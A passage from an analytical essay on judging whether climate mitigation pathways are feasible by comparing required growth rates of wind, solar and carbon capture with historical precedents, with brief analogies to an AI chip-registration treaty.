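Survivorship bias is the mistake of studying only the cases that succeeded. Kahneman's curriculum expert avoided it by mentioning the teams that had given up. If he had counted only the finished curricula, he would have given the same range of years but left out the most important number, the share of teams that failed. Solar power, wind power, railways, gas pipelines, ammonia synthesis and liquefied natural gas all became large industries, so the estimates in the table show how big direct air capture might get if it succeeds, but not how likely it is to fail. For a treaty or an agency, analysts can avoid the same bias by starting from a list of attempts, including treaties that negotiators abandoned and agencies that governments announced but never funded.

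Whether a one-sided sample is misleading depends on the question. Vinichenko and colleagues kept only declines of more than 5% and left out 97 declines in which the fuel returned to its starting level within ten years. The remaining 43 cases are good evidence of how fast lasting declines have gone, because adding slower ones would not change the top speed. But they would give a far too optimistic picture of what governments usually achieve.

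People can also pick cases to fit a conclusion they already hold, often without noticing. A supporter of direct air capture may think of solar panels, while a sceptic thinks of pipelines. Similarly, a campaigner for an AI treaty can cite the quickest arms control agreement, and an opponent can cite the slowest. It is a warning sign when someone gives an example without a rule for choosing it. If the campaigner explains what makes the quick treaty relevant, anyone can look up the other treaties that fit the same description.

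Rejecting every historical case because the future will be different is a subtler form of cherry-picking. The reasons given are that climate policy will be stronger, renewable energy will be cheaper, and poorer countries will learn from the pioneers. Jewell and Cherp answer that the same forces were already at work in the past. Governments pushed energy transitions then too, costs fell and latecomers borrowed technology, while established industries resisted and weak institutions slowed things down. Historical rates of change reflect the combined effect of all these forces. Anyone who expects a different result in the future should explain why their balance has changed, and sometimes there will be a good explanation.

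The third error is circular reasoning. Jewell and Cherp allow official plans and targets as reference cases because a government knows a lot about what it can do in the next few years. But a plan can't test a pathway if it took its numbers from that pathway. If a ministry adopts a climate scenario's date for closing its coal plants, the match is no evidence that the date is realistic. The same would be true if a government copied the 120-day deadline for registering AI chips from MIRI's draft treaty into its own programme. Vinichenko and colleagues sensibly checked pledges against history. They found that members of the Powering Past Coal Alliance, a group of governments that have promised to end conventional coal power, had not promised faster change than countries of similar size had already achieved.

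### The reference-class problem

Even a checker who avoids all these errors must decide which group of past events to use, because any event belongs to many groups with different track records. A halt to large AI training runs negotiated by the United States and China would be an arms control agreement, an agreement between those two countries, a restriction on a profitable commercial technology, and a treaty that depends on inspectors. Statisticians and philosophers call this the reference-class problem. More data can't solve it, because data give only the rate within each group, and the checker still has to choose which group's rate to use.

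Choosing the group of historical cases takes knowledge of how the process works, so the outside view includes some of the inside view from the start. This is a serious objection to the outside view, which is supposed to be the more objective of the two.

The best reply is to use several reference classes, declare them before looking up the speeds, and report the result for every one. The checker should specify in advance what qualifies a case for each class, which sizes and dates count, and how failures, emergencies and unfinished cases will be treated. If the classes give similar results, the choice between them matters little. If the results differ, the reader sees the whole range instead of only the end that the checker preferred. Zurbriggen and colleagues came close to this by reporting three reference technologies side by side, although they chose the three partly because their growth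 rates were known to differ.

Declaring the classes in advance does not make the choice blind, because most people who study energy already know that solar power grew fast and nuclear power stalled. Asking someone who doesn't know the record to write the criteria helps, as does having people with opposite expectations each nominate a class. Neither precaution helps if every class leaves out something important, which is a real possibility for a treaty on a technology as new as AI.

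A disagreement between classes can still be informative. For direct air capture, wind power and ammonia synthesis give different answers largely because factories can mass-produce wind turbines but not ammonia plants. The choice between the two comparisons then depends on whether factories can mass-produce capture machines, which engineers can find out.

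## Measuring how fast technologies have grown

After choosing reference cases, the checker measures how fast each technology grew. This is hard because new technologies don't grow at a steady pace. Wind power in a country may grow slowly for 15 years, quickly for ten and then slowly again. Any single growth rate depends on which years the checker picks and what they count.

### The S-curve

The use of a successful technology usually follows an S-shaped curve over time. *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* (Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, 2026) describes the phases for wind and solar power. In the formative phase, the technology is expensive and often fails, and its growth is erratic. Growth becomes consistent at take-off, which countries typically reach when onshore wind supplies about 0.8% of their electricity, or solar panels about 1%. Growth then accelerates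 because builders gain experience, larger factories lower the price and the industry wins political support. Meanwhile, obstacles accumulate as good sites run out, neighbours object and grids struggle to absorb the power. Growth peaks when these obstacles balance the forces driving it, and eventually it slows.

The usual formula for this shape is the logistic function:

C(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

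Here C(t) is the amount in use in year t, L is the final level, k sets how steep the curve is, and t0 is the midpoint, the year in which C reaches half of L. The number e is about 2.718. Differentiating the formula gives the speed of growth at any moment:

growth per year = k × C × (1 − C/L)

The first part, k × C, makes growth proportional to what already exists, which is exponential growth. The bracket is the share of the final level still to be filled, and it shrinks towards zero as the technology fills its market. The product is zero when C is 0 and zero again when C equals L, and it is highest exactly halfway, at C = L/2. Putting that value in gives the peak growth rate, usually written G:

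G = k × (L/2) × (1/2) = kL/4

Suppose wind power in some country will eventually supply 30% of the electricity, with k equal to 0.2 and a midpoint of 2030. The peak growth rate is 0.2 × 30 / 4 = 1.5 percentage points of the electricity supply a year. Wind power takes ln(81)/k years, or about 22 years, to go from 10% to 90% of its final level, so this growth runs from 2019 to 2041.

| Year | Share of electricity | Points added per year | Yearly growth, as a percentage of the existing amount |
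|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1% | 0.19 | 19% |
| 2019 | 3% | 0.54 | 18% |
| 2030 | 15% | 1.5 | 10% |
| 2041 | 27% | 0.54 | 2% |

### Four measures of the same curve

In this table, only the age of the imaginary country's wind industry changes from row to row, yet its speed of growth ranges from 2% to 19% a year. Analysts have used four main measures of growth, and each can mislead.

The formula for the growth rate needed to meet a pathway's deadlines uses yearly percentage growth. This measure is highest when a technology is tiny, which is also when it matters least. A fall in percentage growth can be mistaken for a decline in construction. In the table, wind power's growth rate nearly halves between 2019 and 2030, although the amount the country builds each year almost triples.

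Absolute additions, such as gigawatts built per year, are easy to understand and look up, but they don't indicate what stage a technology has reached. The country adds 0.54 points a year both in 2019, when the boom is starting, and in 2041, when it is nearly over. Absolute additions also depend on the averaging period. The country adds an average of 0.93 points a year between 2013 and 2041, well below its peak of 1.5.

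The duration of a transition is the time a technology takes to grow from 10% to 90% of its final level. It covers most of the technology's growth, so the analyst doesn't have to choose which years to measure. But a technology that stops at 3% of the market can take just as long as one that reaches 30%, so the duration means little without the final level. The analyst also has to know the final level to calculate the duration, which rules out most technologies that are still growing.

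G is peak additions as a share of the market, with C measured as a percentage of the total. It captures the fastest sustained growth and adjusts for country size. However, it can be measured only in countries that have passed the midpoint, so the sample excludes those where growth is still accelerating, which may turn out to be the fastest.

### Dividing by the size of the system

Ten gigawatts of new wind turbines in one year would be a very large addition to Denmark's energy system but a small one to China's. Normalisation, which divides additions by the size of the system, makes the two countries comparable. Comparisons across time need the same step, because the world's energy system was much smaller in 1980 than it will be in 2040, and a larger system has more money, factories and trained workers.

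*Comparing future patterns of energy system change in 2°C scenarios* (van Sluisveld, Harmsen and colleagues, 2015) compared scenarios from five climate models with history and found that the result depended on the measure used. Measured in gigawatts a year, construction mostly stayed within past records until 2030. After 2030, wind and solar power grew faster than any power technology ever had, including coal, in the scenarios that limit warming to 2°C. When the team divided the same additions by the world's gross domestic product (GDP), most technologies stayed within the historical range, though wind and solar could still exceed it after 2030. Investment in electricity supply rose from about 1.5 trillion dollars a year to 2.5 trillion, which is unprecedented as a sum but not as a share of GDP.

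The choice of divisor also matters. Van Sluisveld and colleagues found that scenarios were less likely to break historical records when they divided by GDP or total investment than when they divided by energy use. This difference can arise when the economy grows faster than energy use. Suppose that over 40 years the economy grows by 3% a year and energy use by 1% a year, making them 3.26 and 1.49 times larger. If the industry builds three times as many power plants a year at the end as at the start, annual construction has fallen by 8% relative to GDP but doubled relative to energy use.

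Van Sluisveld and colleagues suggest choosing a divisor that suits both the thing measured and the question. For construction, total capacity or energy use is the natural choice, while GDP makes sense if the question is whether the world can afford it. This rule seems right to me for energy, and it carries over to other quantities.

If governments double the number of AI chips they monitor while the world's stock of chips triples, the monitored share falls even though the count rises, and an inspector should care about the share.

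Some scenarios require faster change than has occurred historically, even after normalisation. In the 2°C scenarios, global emissions fall by about 5% a year after 2030. Sweden's emissions fell by 2–3% a year between 1974 and 2000, and those of the former Soviet bloc countries fell by 2–4% a year after the bloc's collapse. Per unit of GDP, emissions in the scenarios fall by 6–10% a year by 2050, compared with about 1% a year worldwide since 1970 and 3–5% in the fastest Asian regions. In *Quantifying Decarbonization Speed Across Climate Scenarios*, Zhang (2026) instead used carbon dioxide per unit of energy. The European Union took almost 60 years from 1965 to halve that figure, and about 70% of the 126 scenarios Zhang examined halve it faster.

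### Why studies of similar history disagreed

Between 2009 and 2017, several teams compared the growth of low-carbon technologies in climate scenarios with the growth of older technologies. According to Jewell and Cherp, some teams found that technologies grew faster in the scenarios than in the past, some did not, and some had mixed results. The teams disagreed even though they drew on much the same history, including that of coal, gas and nuclear power.

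Kramer and Haigh, in *No quick switch to low-carbon energy* (2009), measured the energy that each source supplied worldwide, in exajoules, and proposed two "laws" of growth. Under the first, a new energy technology grows by about 26% a year, or tenfold in a decade, until it supplies around 1% of the world's energy. Under the second, its growth then becomes linear, because it is mostly limited by how fast older equipment wears out. The scenarios they tested, from the oil company Shell, had renewables growing faster than these laws allow.

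Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2012), in *Future capacity growth of energy technologies*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They fitted logistic curves to eight technologies, among them oil refineries, nuclear power, jet aircraft, cars and compact fluorescent light bulbs. For each one they recorded the duration of growth and the final level, which they divided by the world's energy use at the curve's midpoint. The eight points fell close to a single line, on which each extra ten years of growth goes with a final level about 4.5 times higher. They then did the same for six low-carbon power technologies in eight scenarios from one model. Most took longer to reach a given level than the historical line would suggest. Nuclear power was the extreme case, with durations of more than 85 years in the scenarios against 19 in the past.

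Wilson and colleagues were right to treat this result with caution. It rests on only eight points, and the gap narrowed when they included only past power technologies. Their method also leaves out anything still growing exponentially, which at the time included wind and solar power worldwide. For nuclear power, they fitted one curve to past and future data together, which could lengthen the estimated duration by treating a boom in the 1970s and another after 2030 as a single slow rise. They got broadly similar results with a second model, so a quirk of the first is unlikely to explain the result.

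Loftus and colleagues (2015) divided new power capacity by world GDP and found most scenarios broadly in line with past growth. The exceptions were scenarios that restricted some low-carbon technologies and so required the others to grow at unprecedented rates.

Iyer and colleagues (2015) collected the average yearly growth of more than 35 technologies, from railways (4%) to wind power in Denmark (20%), and used the range to cap growth in a climate model. With every low-carbon technology capped at 5% a year, the model could not meet its target of holding greenhouse gases at 450 parts per million. At 10% it could, provided that global action began by 2020. At 15% it could even after a delay of 30 years, though at a higher cost. The results therefore depend on the cap, but Iyer's team did not state the periods over which they had averaged the historical rates, as Napp and colleagues later pointed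 out.

| Study | What the researchers measured | What they divided by | Scenarios compared with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kramer and Haigh | Energy supplied | Nothing | Faster |
| Wilson and colleagues | Duration and final level | Total energy use | Mostly slower |
| Loftus and colleagues | New capacity | GDP | Mostly similar |
| Iyer and colleagues | Yearly percentage growth | Not needed | Depends on the cap and the starting date |
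| van Sluisveld and colleagues | New capacity, duration, emissions, investment | Nothing, GDP or energy use | Mixed |

The studies also tested different scenarios. Wilson and colleagues included some with no climate policy, in which technology growth ought to look slower. To isolate the effect of the measure, researchers would need to apply several measures to the same scenario.

Napp, Bernie and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Feasibility of Low-Carbon Scenarios Using Historical Energy Transitions Analysis*, did so. They started from one 2°C scenario, in which wind power grew from 295 gigawatts to more than 6,800 between 2020 and 2030. That is 37% a year, and the highest historical average they had found was about 20%. They capped wind, solar and carbon capture at 20% a year, and the model still met the target. Then they ran further tests on the capped version:

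- New wind and solar capacity, in gigawatts a year, far exceeded past records.
- On Wilson and colleagues' chart of duration against final level, the technologies broadly matched history, except for wind, which grew too fast.
- Each technology followed a plausible S-curve.
- Solar power kept growing exponentially after passing 1% of the world's energy, contrary to Kramer and Haigh's second law.
- Coal declined faster than any major fuel had.

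So the same scenario passes on some measures and fails on others. It would seem unprecedented if judged only by absolute additions, but if judged only by the duration chart, wind would be almost the only problem.

Napp and colleagues concluded that the scenario changed faster than history supports, because they required it to pass every test. When they limited wind growth to 5% a year and solar growth to 4% after 2040, and kept coal plants running for longer, the model could no longer meet 2°C. The lowest warming it could reach was about 2.1°C, at more than double the original cost. However, they based these limits on historical averages, including a few of the strictest. Danish wind power's 20% is an average over 31 years, so growth must have been faster in some of those years.

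### Peak growth of wind and solar power

Comparing peak growth rates avoids some of these problems. *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power* (Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2021) fitted growth curves to the 60 countries that account for about 95% of the world's electricity. Where growth had stopped accelerating, it measured G as a share of the country's total electricity supply. Growth in onshore wind had typically peaked at 0.8% of supply a year, with the middle half of countries between 0.6% and 1.1%. Growth in solar power had typically peaked at 0.6%, with the middle half between 0.4% and 0.9%.

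Half of the scenarios compatible with 1.5°C have wind power growing by more than 1.3% of the world's electricity supply a year, and solar power by more than 1.4%. These rates are harder to reach for the world than for one country. The world's rate is an average of national rates, weighted by the size of each country's electricity supply. Because countries introduce technologies at different times, their peaks do not coincide, and the world's peak should normally be lower than a typical country's. For wind power to reach 1.3% worldwide, countries would on average have to exceed most past national peaks, all in the same years.

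Among larger countries, only Germany had kept onshore wind growing at the pace of the median scenario. Cherp said in *Expansion of wind and solar power too slow to stop climate change* (2021) that the whole world would have to build wind power as fast as Germany recently had. *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?*, the researchers' Breakthrough Institute article about their analysis, concluded that other low-carbon technologies might need more attention from policymakers.

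Unlike Loftus and colleagues, this study divided growth by system size and still found technologies growing faster in the scenarios than they have historically. It assumes that a country whose growth has levelled off has shown its top speed, which is a weak point because some countries have since sped up again.

### Why early data cannot reveal the final level

It is tempting to fit a logistic curve to the first years of a technology's growth and read off where it will end. The mathematics explains why this fails. While C is small compared with L, the logistic function is almost identical to a plain exponential:

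C(t) ≈ L × e^(k(t − t0))

Doubling L and moving the midpoint later by ln(2)/k years, or about three and a half years when k is 0.2, leaves this expression unchanged. A technology that will level off at 20% of the market therefore looks the same early on as one that will level off at 40%. When each supplies 1%, the first is growing by 19% a year and the second by 19.5%, a difference too small to detect given how much output varies between windy or cloudy years and normal ones.

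Better data would not solve the whole problem, because the things that eventually slow a technology down, such as local opposition or a crowded grid, have hardly begun to act in its early years and leave little trace in the data. Growth may also fall when a country cuts its subsidies and pick up again when it restores them. Jakhmola and colleagues call the resulting bursts of growth "pulses". An analyst who fits a curve during a lull will mistake it for the approach to the final level, and one who fits it during a burst may miss the slowdown ahead.

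Jakhmola and colleagues tested how stable the fitted curves are by cutting historical data off at successive dates and refitting. Their estimates of L, the final level, changed a lot as they added new years, while their estimates of G, the peak growth rate, were much steadier. Once a country has passed the midpoint of its curve, its fastest growth is in the data, but its final level is still a guess. That is a good reason to check pathways against peak rates rather than final levels.

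### PROLONG

Jakhmola and colleagues built this lesson into a forecasting model, PROLONG, short for "probabilistic model of technology growth". It uses countries that adopted wind and solar power early to estimate how far the rest of the world's growth might go. It works in five steps:

1. Find the year of take-off in each country with a statistical test for a lasting upward change in the trend, and discard the erratic data from before it.
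2. Fit curves to the remaining data to estimate k, and also G in countries past the midpoint.
3. Simulate 13,000 imaginary worlds for each technology. Each world has 150 countries scaled to the sizes of real ones, and each country takes off in its own year. Some follow a single S-curve and others two in succession, to represent pulses.
4. Cut the imaginary countries' records short, and train a machine-learning model to predict the imaginary world's k and G from what is left.
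5. Feed the real countries' k and G into the trained model, which returns a range of global growth paths with probabilities attached.

The simulations are needed because the real world is a single, unfinished example, which isn't enough to learn how national growth adds up to global growth. The results therefore depend on how realistic the simulated worlds are. To reduce that risk, Jakhmola and colleagues drew the simulation settings from deliberately broad ranges.

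They then tested PROLONG with hindcasts, which are forecasts of the past made with only the data available at an earlier date. Using data up to 2015, they projected what shares of the world's electricity onshore wind and solar power would supply in 2023.

| | Onshore wind, 2023 | Solar, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share | 7% | 5.3% |
| PROLONG (median) | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Exponential curve fitted to global data | 13% | 12% |
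| Logistic curve fitted to global data | 5% | 1.5% |

The exponential curve includes no slowdown, so it overshot by about a factor of two. The logistic curve levelled off far too early, and for solar power it was off by more than a factor of three. PROLONG missed by less than a percentage point in both cases. It was also more accurate than the simpler methods for nuclear power, gas-fired power stations and mobile phones, and closer to the outcomes for wind and solar than the International Energy Agency's "current policy" scenarios.

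This test is slightly easier than it looks, because Jakhmola and colleagues trained several versions of the model, with different assumptions about pulses, and kept whichever did best in the hindcasts for each technology. They also designed the method in the 2020s, knowing that solar power had boomed. The actual share for wind fell just below the 7.1–8.8% range to which PROLONG gave a 50% chance, but this doesn't count as a failure, since half of all outcomes should fall outside such a range. The fairest test will be how well the model predicts the years after 2023, because nobody could have used that data to choose it.

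### The pledge to triple renewables

At the COP28 climate summit in 2023, more than 130 countries pledged to triple the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030. The pledge sets a single target for all renewables, so Jakhmola and colleagues used a separate energy scenario to work out what it implies for wind and solar power.

| Share of the world's electricity in 2030 | Onshore wind | Solar |
|---|---|---|
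| PROLONG, median | 13.4% | 12.3% |
| PROLONG, 5th to 95th percentile | 11.5–16.7% | 8.5–18.1% |
| Implied by the pledge | 16% | 19% |
| Median scenario likely to stay below 2°C | 12% | 12.1% |
| Median scenario for 1.5°C with little or no overshoot | 21% | 23.3% |

The pledge lies near the 95th percentile, so under PROLONG it has roughly a one-in-twenty chance of being met. The pledge is slightly inside the range for wind and slightly outside it for solar. To meet it, wind would have to gain about 1.3 percentage points a year from its 2023 share until 2030, and solar about 2. The typical national peaks that Cherp and colleagues measured are 0.8 for wind and 0.6 for solar. Jakhmola and colleagues estimate that major economies would have to speed up wind growth by 1.4 to 3 times and solar growth by 2 to 5 times.

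PROLONG gives a better outlook for 2°C than the 2021 figures did. Its median is close to the 2°C scenarios for both technologies, and its central projection has onshore wind in Europe and East Asia eventually adding about 1.3 points a year, well above the typical past peak. Napp and colleagues' 5% limit on wind was severe by comparison, since even PROLONG's 5th percentile has wind's share of electricity growing by about 7% a year up to 2030.

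Past records can also be broken. To meet the pledge and then stay on course for 1.5°C, every major region would have to add more than 2.7 percentage points of solar power a year, which is faster than China's record growth in 2024. India's electricity planners are aiming for about 2.4 points a year up to 2030, up from about 1 now. If India came close to that target, it would become a reference case for other large countries and widen the range of speeds that have a precedent.

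PROLONG learns from past trends, so it is of little use for predicting sudden breaks from them, such as a war that cuts off fuel supplies. Jakhmola and colleagues also note that forecasts based on lists of actual projects usually do better over periods shorter than five years. The pledge is due in about four years, so the projects that developers have started are now probably the better guide to whether countries will meet it.

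## Deciding when a required speed is out of range

Past speeds vary from case to case, so researchers have to decide at what speed a plan starts to look too fast. Climate researchers have done this in two ways. Some treat the edge of the reference cases as the feasibility frontier, as Vinichenko and colleagues did with their zones for declining coal. Others choose indicators, such as the share of electricity that wind power gains in a decade, and set a value for each above which a scenario counts as worrying.

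### Plans and failures up to 2030

The most thorough example of the first approach is *Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage and the requirements of climate targets* (Kazlou, Cherp and Jewell, 2024), which covers capture from factories, power stations and the air. Most pathways that meet the Paris climate targets need a lot of carbon capture and storage, but very little exists. The paper sets a separate limit for each phase of the technology's S-curve, because a barely proven technology faces different obstacles from a large industry.

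Growth in the formative phase is too erratic to extrapolate, so the study's estimate for the years up to 2030 is based on a count of projects. Developers have taken five years on average to get from announcing a carbon capture plant to finishing it, so nearly every plant that will run in 2030 had to be announced by 2025. At the time of the study, existing plants could capture about 0.035 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and announced projects would add about 0.3 billion.

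An earlier wave of projects looked just as promising in 2010. Finishing all of them would have brought capacity to about 0.27 billion tonnes a year, but developers reached only about a seventh of that. Kazlou and colleagues built a database of commercial projects going back to 1972 and found a failure rate of 88%. The rate was over 90% for projects at power stations, which dominated the first wave. The newer plans cover a wider mix of industries, and weighting each industry's past failure rate by its share of those plans gives an average of 76%.

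The optimistic case for carbon capture is based on nuclear power in the United States, where developers abandoned 45% of planned plants between 1972 and 1982. Both technologies come in large, expensive, custom-built units. But nuclear power already supplied 3% of American electricity in 1972, so it was more mature than carbon capture is now. The 45% figure may also be too low, because it leaves out any plants that developers abandoned after 1982.

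The optimistic case also assumes that companies would double their plans to 0.6 billion tonnes between 2023 and 2025, or about 42% growth a year. The plans had grown by 108% in 2019 but by 43% in 2022, so this case assumes that growth would stop slowing.

The range for 2030 follows from simple arithmetic:

capacity in 2030 = operating capacity + planned capacity × (1 − failure rate)

- Low end, with the existing plans and 88% failure: 0.035 + 0.3 × 0.12 ≈ 0.07
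- High end, with doubled plans and 45% failure: 0.035 + 0.6 × 0.55 ≈ 0.37

The median 2°C pathway has 0.3 billion tonnes a year in 2030, which is inside the range. The median 1.5°C pathway has 0.9 billion tonnes, which is far outside it.

### Growth from 2030 to 2040

For the 2030s, Kazlou and colleagues compared yearly percentage growth in carbon capture with that of wind, nuclear and solar power in the ten years after each had reached the same share of its own market. They put carbon capture's share in 2030 at 0.3–1.8%, dividing its capacity by the 21 billion tonnes a year that plants could in principle capture.

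| Capacity in 2030 (billion tonnes a year) | 2040, if it grows like wind | 2040, like nuclear | 2040, like solar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 (existing plans, 88% fail) | 0.95 (30% a year) | 1.4 (35%) | 2.2 (41%) |
| 0.11 (existing plans, 76% fail) | 1.2 (27%) | 1.9 (33%) | 2.5 (37%) |
| 0.20 (existing plans, 45% fail) | 2.0 (26%) | 2.8 (30%) | 3.0 (31%) |
| 0.37 (doubled plans, 45% fail) | 2.6 (22%) | 4.3 (28%) | No data |

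Each result comes from ten years of compound growth. The highest is 0.37 × 1.28^10, which is 0.37 × 11.8, or about 4.4. The team reports 4.3, presumably because they rounded only at the end. The last cell is empty because solar power reached the matching share of its market less than ten years before the study.

The growth rates fall towards the bottom of the table because the starting amounts are larger. Ignoring this and applying solar's 41% to a starting amount of 0.37 would give more than 11 billion tonnes in 2040, over half the market.

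Median capacity in 2040 is 2.4 billion tonnes in the 2°C pathways and 3.8 billion in the 1.5°C pathways. Both are within the range of 0.95 to 4.3 billion, so checking only the 2040 totals would reveal little wrong. But 76% of the 1.5°C pathways need more capacity in 2030 than the upper limit, and another 14% start within the limit but grow too fast afterwards. The remaining 10% pass, compared with 44% of the 2°C pathways.

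### The limit on peak growth

For the long run, the team set a limit on G, the peak growth rate as a share of the market. The highest global G among their reference cases was nuclear power's in 1984, at 1.45% of the world's electricity supply a year. The same share of the carbon capture market is about 0.3 billion tonnes of new capacity a year. The median pathways peak at 0.4–0.5 billion tonnes a year, and only 26% of the 1.5°C and 2°C pathways stay within the limit.

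That figure depends on the size of the market, which shrinks in most pathways as the world burns less coal, oil and gas. When Kazlou and colleagues divided peak growth by the market size at the time of the peak instead of in 2022, only 5% passed. Their main result uses the more lenient 2022 market size, and 10% of pathways pass all three tests (14% for 2°C and 4% for 1.5°C). In 95% of the pathways that pass, operators capture less than 600 billion tonnes by 2100, compared with about 1,400 billion in the full set.

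Of the strictest pathways, which barely exceed 1.5°C, only Grubler and colleagues' low-energy scenario passes the test. It uses no carbon capture and relies instead on rapid energy savings that its critics doubted. A pathway can pass one test by moving the difficulty to a step that nobody has tested yet.

The 10% of pathways that pass depends on the assumptions. The 2030 limit matters most, because it removes more pathways than the growth limit for the 2030s and the 2040 limit is a multiple of it. The peak limit is based on one technology in one year. The sensitivity analysis covers 36 combinations of plans, failure rates and growth limits. Even in the most generous, where plans double, no project fails, and carbon capture grows as fast as the equipment that removes sulphur from power station exhaust, only about half of the pathways pass. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but the finding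 that many pathways rely on too much carbon capture is fairly secure.

### What happened to the plans

The optimistic case's prediction can now be checked. According to the International Energy Agency's *CCUS projects around the world are reaching new milestones* (2025), which draws on the agency's project database, plants in early 2025 could capture just over 0.05 billion tonnes a year, and all announced projects would raise that to about 0.43 billion by 2030. Planned additions had thus grown by roughly a quarter, from about 0.3 to about 0.38 billion tonnes, but the optimistic case needed 0.6 billion.

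A year later the total had not grown. The IEA's *Policy and financing momentum sustain CCUS progress despite setbacks* (2026) puts it at around 0.425 billion tonnes, with much of it delayed towards 2035. Most new announcements will come too late for 2030.

With the actual plans and the same 45% failure rate, the upper limit for 2030 falls from 0.37 to about 0.26 billion tonnes (0.05 + 0.38 × 0.55). Growth like nuclear power's, about 29% a year from that starting point, would give 3.3 billion tonnes in 2040. The median 1.5°C pathway is now out of range in 2040 as well as 2030. The median 2°C pathway is still just possible, because Kazlou and colleagues found that growth like wind power's would reach it from a start of 0.26 billion tonnes, but no lower. In a blog post about the study, *Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage*, Jewell described 2°C as "within reach (on tiptoes)" if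 carbon capture grew as fast as other low-carbon technologies had.

Even 0.26 billion tonnes looks high. The Global CCS Institute's *Global Status of CCS 2026* (2026) counted 0.068 billion tonnes of operating capacity at the end of July and 0.056 under construction. If developers finish all of it, capacity will reach about 0.12. To reach 0.26, they would have to start and complete about another 0.14 in under four and a half years. Operating capacity rose by only 0.004 billion tonnes over the previous year, based on the Institute's 2025 figure in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine.

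The low end of the range was too pessimistic, though. The Institute's count for 2026 has almost reached the 0.07 billion tonnes that Kazlou and colleagues gave for 2030. If capacity ends up at 0.12 billion tonnes, about 70% of the plans they started from will have failed, close to their middle estimate of 76%. The comparison is rough, because the Institute counts more capacity than the IEA and some projects under construction are newer than the plans. Still, the adjusted historical rate seems to have been a better guide than the nuclear analogy, and the same may be true of other technologies with a long record of abandoned projects.

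### Thresholds on indicators

Carbon capture is only one of the dozens of demands a pathway makes at once. *A multidimensional feasibility evaluation of low-carbon scenarios* (Brutschin, Pianta and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to compare whole scenarios. It defines feasibility as the degree to which a scenario stays within society's capacity for change in a given period. It then rates each scenario on 24 geophysical, technological, economic, socio-cultural and institutional indicators, giving each indicator a rating of low, medium or high concern in every decade.

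*Finding a feasible path* (2021), a policy brief from IIASA, the Austrian institute where several of the team work, explains the ratings. Low concern means the literature documents such a change. Medium means it is a plausible extrapolation from current knowledge. High means the rate of change is unprecedented and speculative.

| Change within one decade | Medium concern from | High concern from |
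|---|---|---|
| Wind power's share of electricity, and likewise solar's | +10 percentage points | +20 points |
| Nuclear power's share of electricity | +5 points | +10 points |
| Share of electricity from coal with carbon capture | +2 points | +5 points |
| Total energy demand | −10% | −20% |
| Coal power that closes before the end of its normal life | 20% | 50% |

Nuclear power and carbon capture have stricter limits than wind and solar because they come in large units. The pledge to triple renewables requires solar power to gain about 2 percentage points a year, which is right at the solar threshold for high concern if sustained for a decade.

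For institutions, Brutschin and colleagues compared the speed of emission cuts with the quality of government. They used the World Bank's governance indicators and an index of countries' environmental performance to find the level of governance associated with strong environmental policy. They then used data from the European Union to measure how fast well-governed countries had cut emissions. A region is of high concern if its governance is below that level and it cuts emissions per person by more than 20% in a decade.

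Climate scenarios do not cover future governance, so the indicator relies on projections based on income per person, education, and gender equality in education. As a result, it partly measures wealth.

They applied this to 90 scenarios that reach 1.5°C. Institutions were the largest concern by a wide margin, mainly in Asia, Africa, the Middle East, and Russia and its neighbours. Concern was modest in the rich countries of the OECD. The models select the cheapest emissions cuts, many of which are in developing countries, and don't account for whether governments there could carry them out. A plan that shifted more of the cuts to rich countries would cost more but might be easier to carry out.

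### Government capacity as a limit inside the models

A rating can only label a scenario that already exists. Bertram, Brutschin and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility of peak temperature targets in light of institutional constraints*, instead gave the limits to eight integrated assessment models and let the models look for the best remaining route. They used one World Bank indicator, government effectiveness, which rates how well a country makes and carries out policy. In each region it determined two caps:

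- how high the price on carbon emissions could go, both in absolute terms and relative to the region with the highest price
- how fast emissions could fall in a year, based partly on how fast countries had cut sulphur dioxide in the past

The caps loosen over the century as projected governance improves. Sulphur dioxide is a convenient stand-in for carbon dioxide because many countries have cut it. But a power station can remove its sulphur by adding equipment, while cutting its carbon dioxide usually means replacing the station, so the caps may be too loose.

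The most ambitious scenarios had about a 50% chance of keeping peak warming below 1.6°C without the institutional limits, and a 5–45% chance with them, depending on the model and the other assumptions. When Bertram and colleagues also froze governance at its 2020 level, limited how fast clean technologies could spread and assumed no special effort to save energy, the chance of staying below even 2°C was only 30–50%.

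In a second set of runs, every scenario had to keep to the same total emissions. The institutional limits slowed cuts in regions with weak governments, so regions with strong governments had to cut faster, and in most models their carbon prices rose to two or three times the level in the cheapest scenario. Limits on technology had little effect by themselves, but combining them with the institutional limits raised those prices to three or four times that level, because the regions that had to cut fastest were also the ones that reached the technology limits. Lower energy demand in rich countries and faster electrification brought the prices back down to about double the level in the cheapest scenario.

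The models disagree a lot. With limits on both institutions and technology, three of them could hold further emissions to 550–700 billion tonnes, which gives about a 75% chance of staying below 1.8°C. Three others needed 900–1,000 billion, which gives about a 40% chance. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its size. The method also assumes that a government's general competence determines how fast it can cut emissions, so it does not account for shocks such as the oil crises.

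A checker could make the same comparison for an AI treaty. Scher and colleagues' draft gives every member 120 days to register its chips, regardless of its administrative capacity. That capacity would probably matter less at the start, when the agreement depends mainly on the United States and China, than later, when it has to cover every country where someone could hide a cluster.

### The Consortium's current criteria

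The Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC), an association of research groups that build these models, now publishes common thresholds. Verpoort, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) provide them in machine-readable form in *Scenario Evaluation Criteria*, so that different groups can apply the same standards. The thresholds were developed for the Scenario Compass Initiative, a growing public collection of scenarios. They could become influential because the IAMC offers the collection as data for the next IPCC assessment (*Call for scenario submissions to the Scenario Compass Initiative*).

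Some of the criteria test whether a scenario matches the recent past, and others whether it would harm nature or food supplies. The ones about speed come under "feasibility concern". The Consortium's summary of the criteria defines these upper limits:

| Capacity | Medium concern above | High concern above |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon capture, 2030 | Operating plants, those under construction and a fifth of other plans, plus 5% | Everything announced, plus 10% |
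| Carbon capture, 2035 and 2040 | 1.3 and 4.3 billion tonnes a year | No limit |
| Nuclear, 2030 | Operating plants and three-quarters of those under construction, plus 5% | The International Atomic Energy Agency's highest estimate, plus 10% |
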